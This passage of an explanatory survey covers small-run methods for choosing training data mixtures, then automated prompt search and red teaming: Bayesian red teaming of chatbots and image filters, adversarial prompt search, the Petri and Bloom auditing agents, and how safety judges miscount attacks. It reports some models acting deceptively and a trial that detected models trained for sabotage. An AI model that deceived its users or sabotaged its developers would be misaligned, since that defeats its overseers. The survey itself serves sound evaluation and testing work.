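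| | 1 million parameters | 60 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen mixtures | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| Linear regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| LightGBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The correlation hardly falls between the smallest models and models a thousand times larger, but the last column is based on only 64 mixtures. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* repeats the analysis and gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 0.98 for LightGBM's correlation at one billion parameters. In that analysis, the regression ranked 93% of mixture pairs correctly.

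The mixture found by the search averaged 47.3 on benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for the mixture chosen by the creators of the Pile. DoReMi, an earlier automatic method that needed ten times as much computing, reached 46.8, as did training on web pages alone. Most of the improvement over the human choice therefore seems to come from using more web text, and the search added about half a point.

For a fixed budget, many short runs were more useful than fewer long ones. A regression fitted to 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each ranked mixtures better than one fitted to 128 models trained on 0.8 billion tokens each.

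### Getting more from the same small runs

Liu and colleagues drew their mixtures at random, which is easy but may waste runs on mixtures that add little information. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* takes its alternative from the statistics of recipes and chemical formulas, where the ingredients also have to add up to 100%. It models the loss as

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j ,$$

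where $x_i$ is the share of source $i$. The coefficient $\beta_{ij}$ is negative if two sources do better together than their separate effects suggest. Scientific papers from arXiv look unhelpful on their own, for example, but their coefficient with web pages is −2.62. In a mixture of half arXiv and half web pages, this lowers the predicted loss by $2.62 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or about 0.66.

With 17 sources, the formula has 153 coefficients. A program can search for the set of mixtures that would make the formula's predictions least variable on average. The resulting sets consist mostly of runs on one source alone or on two sources in equal parts. Most of the random mixtures in *RegMix* instead contain a little of many sources. In simulations, about 350 designed runs ranked the billion-parameter models as well as the original 512 runs did. The paper's summary gives a more cautious saving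 of about 25%.

Those simulations calculated losses from a quadratic surface of the kind shown above instead of training models. The analysis then fitted the same kind of surface to those losses, which favours the design. The advantage remained when the losses came from a surface without interactions, but real losses may follow neither formula. A training run on a single small source would also have to repeat its text many times, which can change the result.

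In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) found that the number of small runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. Their rule is three runs for each source plus three more, which would be 54 for the 17 sources in *RegMix*. They also found that the best type of regression depends on the number of runs, which helps explain why earlier papers each recommended a different one.

Their work supported Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers kept adding, removing and splitting data sources. To save the compute of a full search after every change, they froze the proportions among the unaffected sources and searched only over that group's total share and the shares of the changed sources. If five new sources join 50 old ones, the search sets six shares instead of 55. Over five updates that ended with 64 sources, this method kept 95% of the improvement from full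 searches and needed 74% fewer small runs. It works less well if a new source helps with the same tasks as an old one. For example, a new collection of code might reduce the need for the old code, but the search cannot lower the old code's share relative to the other frozen sources.

**Choosing runs one at a time.** RegMix fits its regression after all the small runs have finished. Wen and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process to choose each run based on earlier results. Their models handle both images and text. One search set the shares of five kinds of training task, and another set the shares of ten kinds of image. They gave their method and RegMix 50 runs each for the tasks and 200 each for the images, all with a half-billion-parameter model. They then trained seven-billion-parameter models on the chosen mixtures and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks.

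| | RegMix | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, task mixture | 46.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, image mixture | 40.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task mixture | 52.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, image mixture | 46.8 | 47.2 |

The advantage is large on the first model and small on the second. In the last row it depends on a single benchmark, DocVQA, which tests question answering on scanned documents. Averaged over the other nine, RegMix leads by 49.3 to 47.2. The Gaussian process's image mixture scores for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also differ by 0.2 points or less on eight of the ten benchmarks, which would be surprising for two models trained separately. The evidence for the second model therefore looks weak until someone repeats the experiment.

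**Mixtures that change during training.** The best mixture at the start of a run may not be the best one at the end. RegMix uses only the last point of each small run's learning curve, while *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole curve. Its regression predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the current step, mixture and loss. At each of five points during the large run, the program chooses the mixture with the lowest predicted next loss.

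The program can plan the whole schedule in advance by feeding each predicted loss into the next prediction. It can also use the large model's actual loss at each point, multiplied by about 1.4 to make it comparable with the loss of a model a thousand times smaller. With 512 small runs, RegMix averaged 47.4 over 13 benchmarks. With 128 small runs, the changing mixtures averaged 47.9 when planned in advance and 48.2 when based on actual losses. With 512 small runs, the mixtures based on actual losses averaged 48.4.

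Zhao and colleagues tried 26 variants, and all of them beat RegMix. But they compared every variant with the same RegMix score, so an unlucky RegMix run would have made all 26 look better. Each small run also used one mixture from start to finish, so the regression was fitted without data on what happens when the mixture changes. Its predictions rely on the assumption that two models with the same loss will respond alike to a new mixture, even if they have learned from different text.

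### How often small-scale rankings hold

A developer who uses small models to choose between two training datasets needs to know how often the dataset that does better at small scale also does better at large scale. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured this by training models of 14 sizes, from four million to one billion parameters, on 25 datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. For each pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the one that did better with small models also had the higher average over three seeds at one billion parameters.

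Ranking the datasets by the results of models with 150 million parameters gave the right order for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. About 60 pairs were in the wrong order. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, and a run with 150 million parameters uses roughly 2% as much compute as a run with a billion. Some of the errors probably involve datasets that are nearly equal, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

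Results from one small model size can't show whether one dataset will overtake another at larger sizes. Fitting a curve to results from several sizes could in principle. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach, and none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same amount of compute. They saw trends cross often, although it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. Errors in the fitted curves may have cancelled out the benefit of extrapolating.

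The accuracy of decisions depended heavily on the choice of score. Small models get most hard questions wrong, so counting correct answers is a poor way to distinguish them. The probability a model gives to the correct answer is more informative, because it can rise from 1% to 10% while the model's answer stays wrong. With scores of this kind, decisions were more than 80% accurate on several benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (coding), with 0.01% of the computing needed for the large model. Changing the score raised the accuracy of decisions on coding tests from little better than chance to about 80%, but did not bring a similar improvement on mathematics tests.

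*DataDecide* can also be used to compare stopping runs early with training smaller models. Results from partial runs led to decisions as good as those from finished runs that used the same amount of compute, so the two methods seem about equally reliable for choosing data, at least at these model sizes.

Researchers disagree about how small the models can be. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues compared small models with billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. The rank correlation was above 0.89 for models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for models with one million, the size used in *RegMix*. They conclude that one-million-parameter models are unreliable for this purpose.

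*RegMix* got 0.97 by comparing the large models with a regression fitted to 512 small runs, which averages out much of the noise in each run, while *Olmix* got 0.73 by comparing each large model with one small run. The papers also used different outcomes. *RegMix* used the loss on web pages, and *Olmix* used 52 tasks that include mathematics and code, about which a one-million-parameter model can learn very little. Zhao and colleagues, who used the *RegMix* data, found almost no difference in the final scores when they replaced the one-million-parameter models with 120-million-parameter ones. For a developer interested in mathematics or code, the advice in *Olmix* is probably the better guide.

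### When the best choice changes with scale

*DataDecide* measures accuracy only up to one billion parameters, and the other comparisons above end at seven billion. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) warn that small models inevitably introduce some bias, and they list poor transfer between models and between validation sets among the field's main problems.

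Some evidence suggests that mixtures that work well for small models also work well for larger ones. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that the ranking of mixtures of two text collections stayed nearly the same between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, as long as the validation text was the same. But the test varied the shares in steps of 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a gradual shift in the best share.

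*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best data mixture shifts with scale. It fits a formula to small runs only, with model size as one of the variables, and uses it to calculate the best mixture for a larger model. A model with 700 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens did better with the mixture calculated for that size than with the one calculated for 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. If this holds more widely, rank invariance (the assumption that mixtures rank the same at every scale) is a useful approximation for telling good mixtures from bad ones but can miss the best one.

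Repetition is one cause of such shifts. Suppose a developer has one billion tokens of excellent mathematics text and tests a mixture with 20% mathematics. A small run of five billion tokens uses each mathematics token once. A full run of 100 billion tokens needs 20 billion tokens of mathematics, so it repeats the text twenty times. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four repetitions did almost no harm. Under that limit, mathematics could make up at most 4% of the full run. *Olmix* adds limits of this kind to the search.

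*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) proposes changing the small run instead, so that it repeats the scarce text as often as the full run will. In the example, the developer would use only 50 million tokens of mathematics in the small run and repeat them twenty times. The small run would then show the harm from repetition as well as the benefit of the mathematics. The paper reports that errors from ignoring repetition grow with model size and with the gap between the small and full runs.

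The best learning rate usually changes more with model size than the best data mixture does, as Yandex's team found when it moved to its large model. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that data choices carry over to larger models more reliably than training algorithm settings do.

The choices of dataset and learning rate also affect each other. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 125 million parameters on a dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of near-duplicates. The original dataset was better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. A developer who used a single rate for both datasets to keep the comparison fair would have chosen the one that suited that rate.

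A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate $\eta$, the change in the validation loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c ,$$

where $a$ measures how well the direction of the step matches the direction that would improve the validation loss, and $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose one dataset has $a = 1.0$ and $c = 1.2$, and another has $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.4$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first lowers the loss by 0.094 and the second by 0.078. With $\eta = 0.8$, the first lowers it by 0.42 and the second by 0.51. The order changes at $\eta = 0.5$.

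Wang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing datasets by training small models at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. The small models train poorly at that rate, but only their ranking of the datasets matters. The researchers tested this on 23 datasets with small models of 125 million parameters and large models of one billion, tuning the large models' settings separately for each dataset. At a standard learning rate, the small models' ranking differed greatly from the large models'. When the small models' rate was thirty times lower, the rank correlation was above 0.95. The proof that the method preserves the order covers only a simplified type of network, and the experiments included no models larger than one billion parameters.

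In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by a formula based on model size and did not tune it for each dataset. Their 80% figure therefore measures how well small models predict which dataset performs best under standard settings. A company that tunes its settings to its chosen data could get a different ranking of datasets.

### Surrogate benchmarks

People who develop search methods need to run many complete searches to compare several methods fairly. A surrogate benchmark lets them do this without training any models. Its builders train a varied sample of configurations, fit a predictor to the results, check it on held-out configurations, and publish it. Anyone can then run a search in which the predictor supplies each score in a fraction of a second. Falkner and colleagues used such a benchmark to test how much faster BOHB runs with more parallel workers. The artificial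 tasks that Klein and colleagues generated with a neural network, and the simulated mixture experiments described above, work the same way.

These benchmarks are especially useful for architecture search, which looks for the best network design, including the type of each layer and the connections between layers. Twenty yes-or-no design choices give $2^{20}$ architectures, or about a million. A team could train 210 of them once each and fit a simple predictor with 21 coefficients, one for each choice and one for the overall average.

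The prediction for an architecture can be more accurate than an actual training run. A single run contains noise with some variance $\sigma^2$. The predictor combines 210 runs, and if its form is correct, the average variance of its predictions for the tested architectures is

$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{\text{coefficients}}{\text{runs}} = \sigma^2 \times \frac{21}{210} = 0.1\,\sigma^2 .$$

This is as precise as the average of ten runs of the same architecture. The estimate for each architecture also uses information from the runs of all the others that share some of its design choices. With 153 coefficients and 512 runs, as in the quadratic formula for data mixtures, the variance is $0.3\,\sigma^2$, about the same as for the average of three runs.

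No predictor has exactly the right form, so predictions also contain an error, of typical size $b$, that more data will not remove. The predictor is more accurate than a single run when $b^2 + 0.1\,\sigma^2 < \sigma^2$, or when $b$ is below about $0.95\,\sigma$. A rough predictor may meet this condition if training runs are noisy. If runs vary little, or a team can run many repeats, real training is better.

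A predictor can be accurate on average and still rank a poor architecture highest. For example, two design choices might each raise accuracy by one point alone but lower it by one point together.

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True change in accuracy | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Prediction of the simple formula | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

A formula that gives each choice one fixed effect can't represent this. When fitted to equal numbers of all four combinations, it predicts the best result for an architecture with neither feature, although using either one alone would be a point better. A search on this benchmark would therefore settle on the wrong design even if the training runs had no noise. Adding a term for the pair would solve the problem, but twenty choices form 190 pairs, too many to fit with 210 runs.

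Searching makes such errors matter more, because a good optimiser seeks out the highest predictions, which are often too optimistic or in a part of the space where the builders trained few architectures. Comparisons between search methods can also be skewed if one method's surrogate resembles the benchmark's predictor. Training the top few architectures shows whether the predicted gains are real, and the results improve the predictor where the search relied on it most.

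## Searching for prompts that improve a model or expose its failures

A prompt takes seconds to test, so a prompt search can run thousands of tests. But a program can't adjust a prompt by small numerical amounts, as it can a learning rate. It can only swap words or rewrite the text, and it usually has no access to the model's internals, so it can't calculate which change would help.

In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) found by accident that a one-letter misspelling in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy. They asked a small model, Llama 3 8B, to name the species of an iris from its measurements. It got 40.9% of the test flowers right when the prompt spelled "versicolor" correctly and 32% when the prompt misspelled it as "versicolour", which is about what guessing among three species would give. After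 optimisation, the correct version reached 88.6% and the misspelled one 68.7%. Part of the loss may come from the scoring, because accuracy would be capped near two thirds if the answers for one species never matched its label.

The same prompt can also give different answers, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. If a prompt triggers a failure in 20% of attempts, a single test misses it 80% of the time, and five tests catch it at least once 67% of the time. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, is specific to one session and may not be reproducible, so they recommend repeated runs.

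### Choosing among prepared instructions and examples

Many applications call a language model several times in a row. To answer a factual question, a program might use one prompt to write search queries and another to write the answer from the articles it finds. Each prompt contains an instruction and some worked examples. Only the final answer gets a score, so a low score does not show which prompt caused it.

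Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' optimiser, MIPRO, starts by preparing candidate instructions and sets of examples for every prompt in a program. To collect examples, it runs the program on training questions and keeps the inputs and outputs of each step whenever the final answer scores well. To get instructions, it has a language model write new ones based on a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the examples. In the question-answering program, it prepared 30 instructions and 30 sets of examples for each of the two prompts, which makes $30^4$, or 810,000, combinations.

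TPE, the density-based surrogate described earlier, then chooses which combinations to test. To save model calls, MIPRO scores each one on a small random batch of training questions. Periodically, it takes the combination with the highest average score and tests it on the full training set. It returns the combination that did best in these full tests.

The budget for 50 tests on all 500 training questions covered about 300 tests on batches, so a batch could have contained at most about 83 questions. For a combination with 50% accuracy, the standard error of its measured accuracy is at least 5.5 percentage points on a batch, compared with 2.2 on all 500 questions. The surrogate reduces the effect of this noise by pooling results across tests. With 30 options in each position and 300 tests, each option appears in ten tests on average, although few combinations appear twice.

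Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report that MIPRO did best on five of seven tasks, by as much as 13 percentage points. The table shows test scores for three of the tasks, averaged over five runs.

| | No optimisation | Random search over examples | Surrogate search over examples | MIPRO (instructions and examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ScoNe) | 69.1 | 75.4 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| Factual questions (HotPotQA) | 36.1 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
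| Finding evidence (HoVer) | 25.3 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 39.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding good examples, which random search also finds. The surrogate's advantage over random search was statistically significant only on the logic puzzles. Random search over examples beat MIPRO on the heart disease task and the correctly spelled iris task. MIPRO's 13-point lead was on a version of HotPotQA in which the required format depended on whether the answer was a person, a place or a date. An instruction can state all such rules, including any that a few examples leave out.

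MIPRO can only choose among the options it prepared at the start, so it can't add a rule that all 30 instructions leave out.

### Rewriting prompts from written feedback

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses test results to write new prompts during the search. When code fails a test, its score is zero, but the compiler's error message gives the cause. GEPA passes such messages to a language model, along with the prompt and the reasoning it produced, and asks for a better prompt. It tests the old and new prompts on the same few training questions. If the new one does better, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool of prompts that it can rewrite later.

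To choose a prompt to rewrite, GEPA first keeps every prompt that has the highest score on at least one validation question. It then drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every question. The prompt it rewrites is therefore not always the one with the best average score.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
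| Prompt B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Prompt C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

In this example, a greedy search would rewrite only A. GEPA discards C, then picks A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter, in proportion to their records. B may contain an instruction that A lacks, and a later rewrite can build on it.

Agrawal and colleagues used four tasks and Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to compare rules for choosing which prompt to rewrite. Their own rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for rewriting from the best four. On the instruction-following task, always rewriting the best prompt lowered the score from the original prompt's 36.9 to 30.4.

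Over six tasks, GEPA raised the average score by 9.6 points on Qwen3 8B and 12.2 on GPT-4.1 Mini, while MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, raised it by 2.6 and 5.6. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 achieved by optimizing prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

On Qwen3 8B, the researchers also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's parameters rather than its prompt. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and gained 3.7 points. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, mostly to score prompts on the validation set. It found its best prompts using feedback from at most 737 training attempts per task. GRPO still did better on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%, a difference of about two problems.

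The same optimiser can search for failures if it rewards wrong answers instead of right ones. Agrawal and colleagues tried this on GPT-5 Mini, requiring that the new prompt keep all the necessary information and not contradict the task. GEPA added irrelevant trivia to the instruction, and accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction in place of the answer. The test therefore exposed a weakness in following the format but showed little about the model's mathematical ability.

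### Bayesian red teaming

Repairing a model requires a varied collection of its failures, whereas a search for a better task prompt only has to find one. In 2023, Lee and colleagues adapted Bayesian optimization to find varied failures. They mainly tested BlenderBot-3B, which is far weaker than current chatbots.

Each search started with a pool of possible inputs. The largest pool held one million questions written by Bloom, an open language model, and others came from collections of ordinary conversations. A search could send up to 20,000 inputs to the chatbot, BlenderBot. A classifier scored each exchange from −1 to 1 for offensiveness, and any score above zero counted as a failure. BlenderBot always chose the most probable next word, so each input always got the same reply and needed only one test. A deployed chatbot that samples its words may give replies that such a search would miss.

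The surrogate is the Gaussian process on text embeddings described earlier. After testing 50 random inputs, the program looks for inputs with a high value of

$$a(x) = g(x) - \lambda\, r(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the classifier's score, $r(x)$ measures how much the wording of $x$ overlaps with the failures found so far, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The program can calculate $r(x)$ without contacting the chatbot, so only $g(x)$ needs a surrogate. The penalty lowers the predicted mean by $\lambda\, r(x)$ and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The program uses expected improvement in $a(x)$ to choose the next inputs.

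Lee and colleagues also changed the value that a new score must beat. In ordinary Bayesian optimization this is the highest score so far, so after one extremely offensive reply, milder failures would offer little expected improvement. To avoid this, they count any score above zero as zero when they set the value. If the surrogate predicts a score of 0.3 for some input, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected improvement over zero is 0.33, ignoring the repetition penalty. Over an earlier record of 0.9, it would be only 0.003, and the search would pass over this input despite its 84% chance of being a failure.

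To handle 20,000 results, the program fits the Gaussian process to at most 1,000 of them, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. It tests inputs in batches of ten, also chosen for variety. Searching one pool of 116,000 inputs took three hours on a single graphics processor.

A second version can replace up to three words in an input before testing it. Trying every edit of every input would take too long, so this version uses two Gaussian processes. The program uses one to choose an input by predicting how high each input could score after editing, and the other to choose an edit by predicting the score of each edited text.

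On the pool of a million questions, 0.8% of randomly chosen inputs led to a failure, or about 160 in 20,000. Choosing inputs with the Gaussian process raised the share to 10.3%. Editing the inputs and using the classifier's score for the input itself as extra information raised it to 41.2%, or about 8,200 failures. The best competing method, a language model fine-tuned on known failures, reached 12.0%, although it used the chatbot's replies to the entire pool, which required a million extra queries.

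These counts come from the classifier, and human raters rejected some of the failures it flagged. The classifier also read the input together with the reply, so it may have flagged some exchanges because of the input alone. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by removing all offensive inputs from the pool and repeating the search. The share of failures fell to 15.6%, still nearly three times the 5.4% of the best competing method.

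### Why a weak predictor helps

Running the classifier on an input takes much less computing than getting the chatbot's reply, so the program can score the whole pool in advance. Lee and colleagues measured how well an input's score predicts the score of the full exchange. The last three columns of the table show the share of 20,000 queries that led to a failure, all without editing. The method in the final column uses both embeddings and the input's own score.

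| Source of the pool | Inputs | Correlation | Random choice | Most offensive inputs first | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B, another language model | 500,000 | 0.46 | 4.2% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 0.35 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 0.41 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

A correlation of 0.24 means that the input's score explains only about 6% of the variation in the exchange's score, so it is nearly useless for judging a single input. It can still help the search, which only has to find a group of 20,000 inputs with more failures than a random group. The search can take that group from the extreme end of a very large pool.

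Suppose the two scores followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.24. The 20,000 most offensive inputs are the top 2% of the Bloom pool, so their average score would be 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their exchanges would then score an average of $0.24 \times 2.4$, or about 0.6, standard deviations above the mean. Failures lie far out in the tail, where a small shift has a large effect, so their share would rise from 0.8% to about 3%.

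The actual share was 7.8%. For the OPT-66B pool, the same calculation gives 21%, but the actual share was 41.5%. The most offensive inputs are better predictors of failure than the overall correlation suggests. This is plausible because most of the inputs in the pool are bland questions, and small differences in their scores are probably only weakly related to the reply.

Another cause of the low percentages in the last two rows is that the search was running out of failures to find. If 1.1% of the 116,000 inputs in ConvAI2 cause failures, the pool contains about 1,300, and a search that finds 960 has found roughly three quarters of them. No surrogate could have done much better with those inputs. When the program could also edit the inputs, the share rose from 4.8% to 45.0%, which is about seven times as many failures as the unedited pool contained.

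### What a diversity term adds and costs

If a search counts only failures, the easiest way to find another is to rephrase a prompt that has already caused one. The surrogate makes this worse because it predicts high scores for prompts similar to those that have already caused failures. A developer could end up with thousands of prompts that all expose the same problem.

Lee and colleagues measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which is based on how many words and pairs of words each text shares with the others in a set. A higher score means more repetition. They always computed it on samples of 100 failures, because larger sets contain more overlap.

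The danger of generating many similar inputs is clearest in the experiment with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where a failure was an image that a safety filter rejected. Using a language model fine-tuned on known failures raised the success rate from 6% for random inputs to 48%, but it also made the inputs more alike, raising their Self-BLEU score from 53 to 71. Bayesian red teaming with editing reached a 71% success rate with a Self-BLEU of 52.

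The penalty leads the search to choose inputs that are less likely to cause a failure but more likely to reveal a new one. Suppose one input resembles earlier findings and has a predicted score of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.8, while another is on a new topic and has a predicted score of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.3$, their values are 0.36 and 0.21, so the program chooses the familiar topic. With $\lambda = 1$, they are −0.2 and 0, so it chooses the new one. The choice switches at $\lambda = 0.6$. A higher weight therefore tends to produce fewer failures per query in the short run.

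Choosing $\lambda$ in advance is difficult, so Lee and colleagues set a target for Self-BLEU instead. The program raises $\lambda$ by 1% when its findings are too repetitive and lowers it by about as much when they are more varied than required. For the version with editing, the researchers set the target slightly below the lowest value among the competing methods. This setting partly explains that version's lead in diversity, but it also found more failures than the other methods while meeting a stricter diversity requirement.

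The same formula can include other properties that a program can calculate without querying the target. Lee and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural language, measured by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The perplexity of the chosen inputs fell from 133 to 94 without reducing success or diversity.

Self-BLEU compares only wording, but two questions with no words in common can expose the same flaw, and two that differ by one word can expose different flaws. *Quality-diversity search* avoids this problem by defining the kinds of result in advance. The program divides the candidates into cells, for example by type of harm and style of question, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, so a strong result in one cell can't displace results in the others. Agrawal and colleagues cite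 a 2015 method of this type, by Mouret and Clune, as the model for GEPA's selection rule, which treats each validation question as a cell.

Dividing the search into more cells also leaves fewer queries for each one. With 100 cells and 5,000 queries, each cell gets 50 queries on average. If only 20 of the cells contain failures, an even split uses 4,000 queries on cells that have none. The search could move queries towards cells that have already produced failures, but it would then take longer to find the other cells that contain them.

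Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured what happens without such rules. Their method, which resembles quality-diversity search, repeatedly changes a set of prompts and keeps those that expose a failure or add variety. The set must meet a minimum level of variety and cover a minimum number of failure categories. They tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on six categories, including deception, leaking data and misusing tools.

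| | Failures found | Categories covered | New types of failure | Diversity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47 | 6 | 12 | 0.81 |
| No diversity rule | 39 | 4 | 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage rule | 44 | 2 | 10 | 0.78 |
| No limit on the number of prompts | 52 | 6 | 13 | 0.83 |

In this experiment, the diversity rule didn't reduce the number of failures found. The search found 47 with the rule and 39 without it, possibly because a search that repeats itself stops finding anything that counts as new. But if the counts vary like those of independent events, the difference has a standard deviation of about nine, so chance could easily explain it. The loss of categories without the coverage rule is more convincing. The search found nearly as many failures as before, but all of them were in two categories.

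The last row gives an idea of how many prompts further searching takes. With a limit of 1,000 prompts, the full method found 4.7 failures per hundred prompts. Without the limit, the rate fell to 1.1 per hundred, so the search needed roughly 3,700 extra prompts to find five more failures. Wei and colleagues obtained all these figures from a single model.

### Auditing agents

Some failures appear only after a long exchange or when a model can use tools. Searching a pool of single questions will miss these failures, however good the search is. Auditing agents are language models that hold whole conversations with the model under test and adapt to its replies.

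Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* starts from a seed instruction, which describes a situation to investigate in ordinary language. An auditor model then talks to the target model, playing the users and simulating the tools. It can also change the target's standing instructions, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another direction. A judge model then scores and summarises the target's behaviour.

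Petri's auditor selects what to try next using its background knowledge of language models and the conversation so far, rather than a statistical surrogate. This lets it explore situations outside a predefined pool, but it doesn't give a numerical estimate of uncertainty as a Gaussian process does. The variety of situations depends mainly on the people who write the seed instructions. If no seed involves financial advice, for example, Petri may never test that area.

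In October 2025, Anthropic applied Petri to 14 models with 111 seed instructions, for a total of 1,554 combinations of model and seed (Marks 2025, *Petri*). If each combination ran once, the whole comparison would have taken far fewer conversations than the 20,000 queries that Lee and colleagues sent to one chatbot, but each conversation took many more steps.

Holguin (2025), in *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool*, writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest rates of problematic behaviour, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 were more deceptive. Some models also reported harmless actions as wrongdoing because the surrounding story sounded suspicious. Anthropic called the results preliminary. People wrote the seeds to provoke problems, so the rates can help compare models on those scenarios but do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary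 use. One of the two best models was Anthropic's own, so independent tests are especially useful. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and results for newer models. It also made the simulated situations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in real use. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate trial that month, in which a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

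Anthropic's Bloom (unrelated to the language model that produced Lee and colleagues' largest pool) takes a single behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it appears. Petri is better for a broad first look at a new model, and Bloom for measuring one behaviour in detail.

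## What the judge's errors do to the findings

Every count of failures in the searches above depends on the judge that scored the replies. A search may test 20,000 prompts, but people can check only a small sample of the replies, so most of the judge's errors stay in the results.

### How judges score an output

The simplest judges look for certain words. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reported many successful attacks on a model. Most of these were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the judge was searching for.

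String matching can also miss nearly all successful attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that had a success rate of zero on every model under a common string-matching judge and up to 43% on GPT models under another judge. It also cites an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT scored the same attack at 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

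A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless text. It runs quickly but can misclassify text unlike its training examples. One classifier flagged replies that contained only a special marker for an unknown word or the end of the text. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared the classifier Llama Guard with a GPT model as judges of replies from five chatbots. Llama Guard marked many harmless replies as unsafe. The GPT judge made this mistake much less often but agreed with people less than Llama Guard did overall, so it must have missed many harmful replies.

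A language-model judge reads the request, the reply and a written standard, so it can consider context, but its accuracy depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found such judges generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A reply can also contain instructions to the judge, so Noumi and colleagues recommend marking the reply off as data that the judge should not obey.

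If the target can use tools, a program can check what happened in its environment. In the agent benchmark ASB, a simulated attacker's tool returns a fixed text when the agent calls it, and the scorer looks for that text (*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, 2026). An attack therefore counts as successful if the agent calls the tool. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), between 5% and 28% of these successes also include a refusal. The agent has really failed in these cases if the call alone does the damage, but not if the question is whether it went along with the attack.

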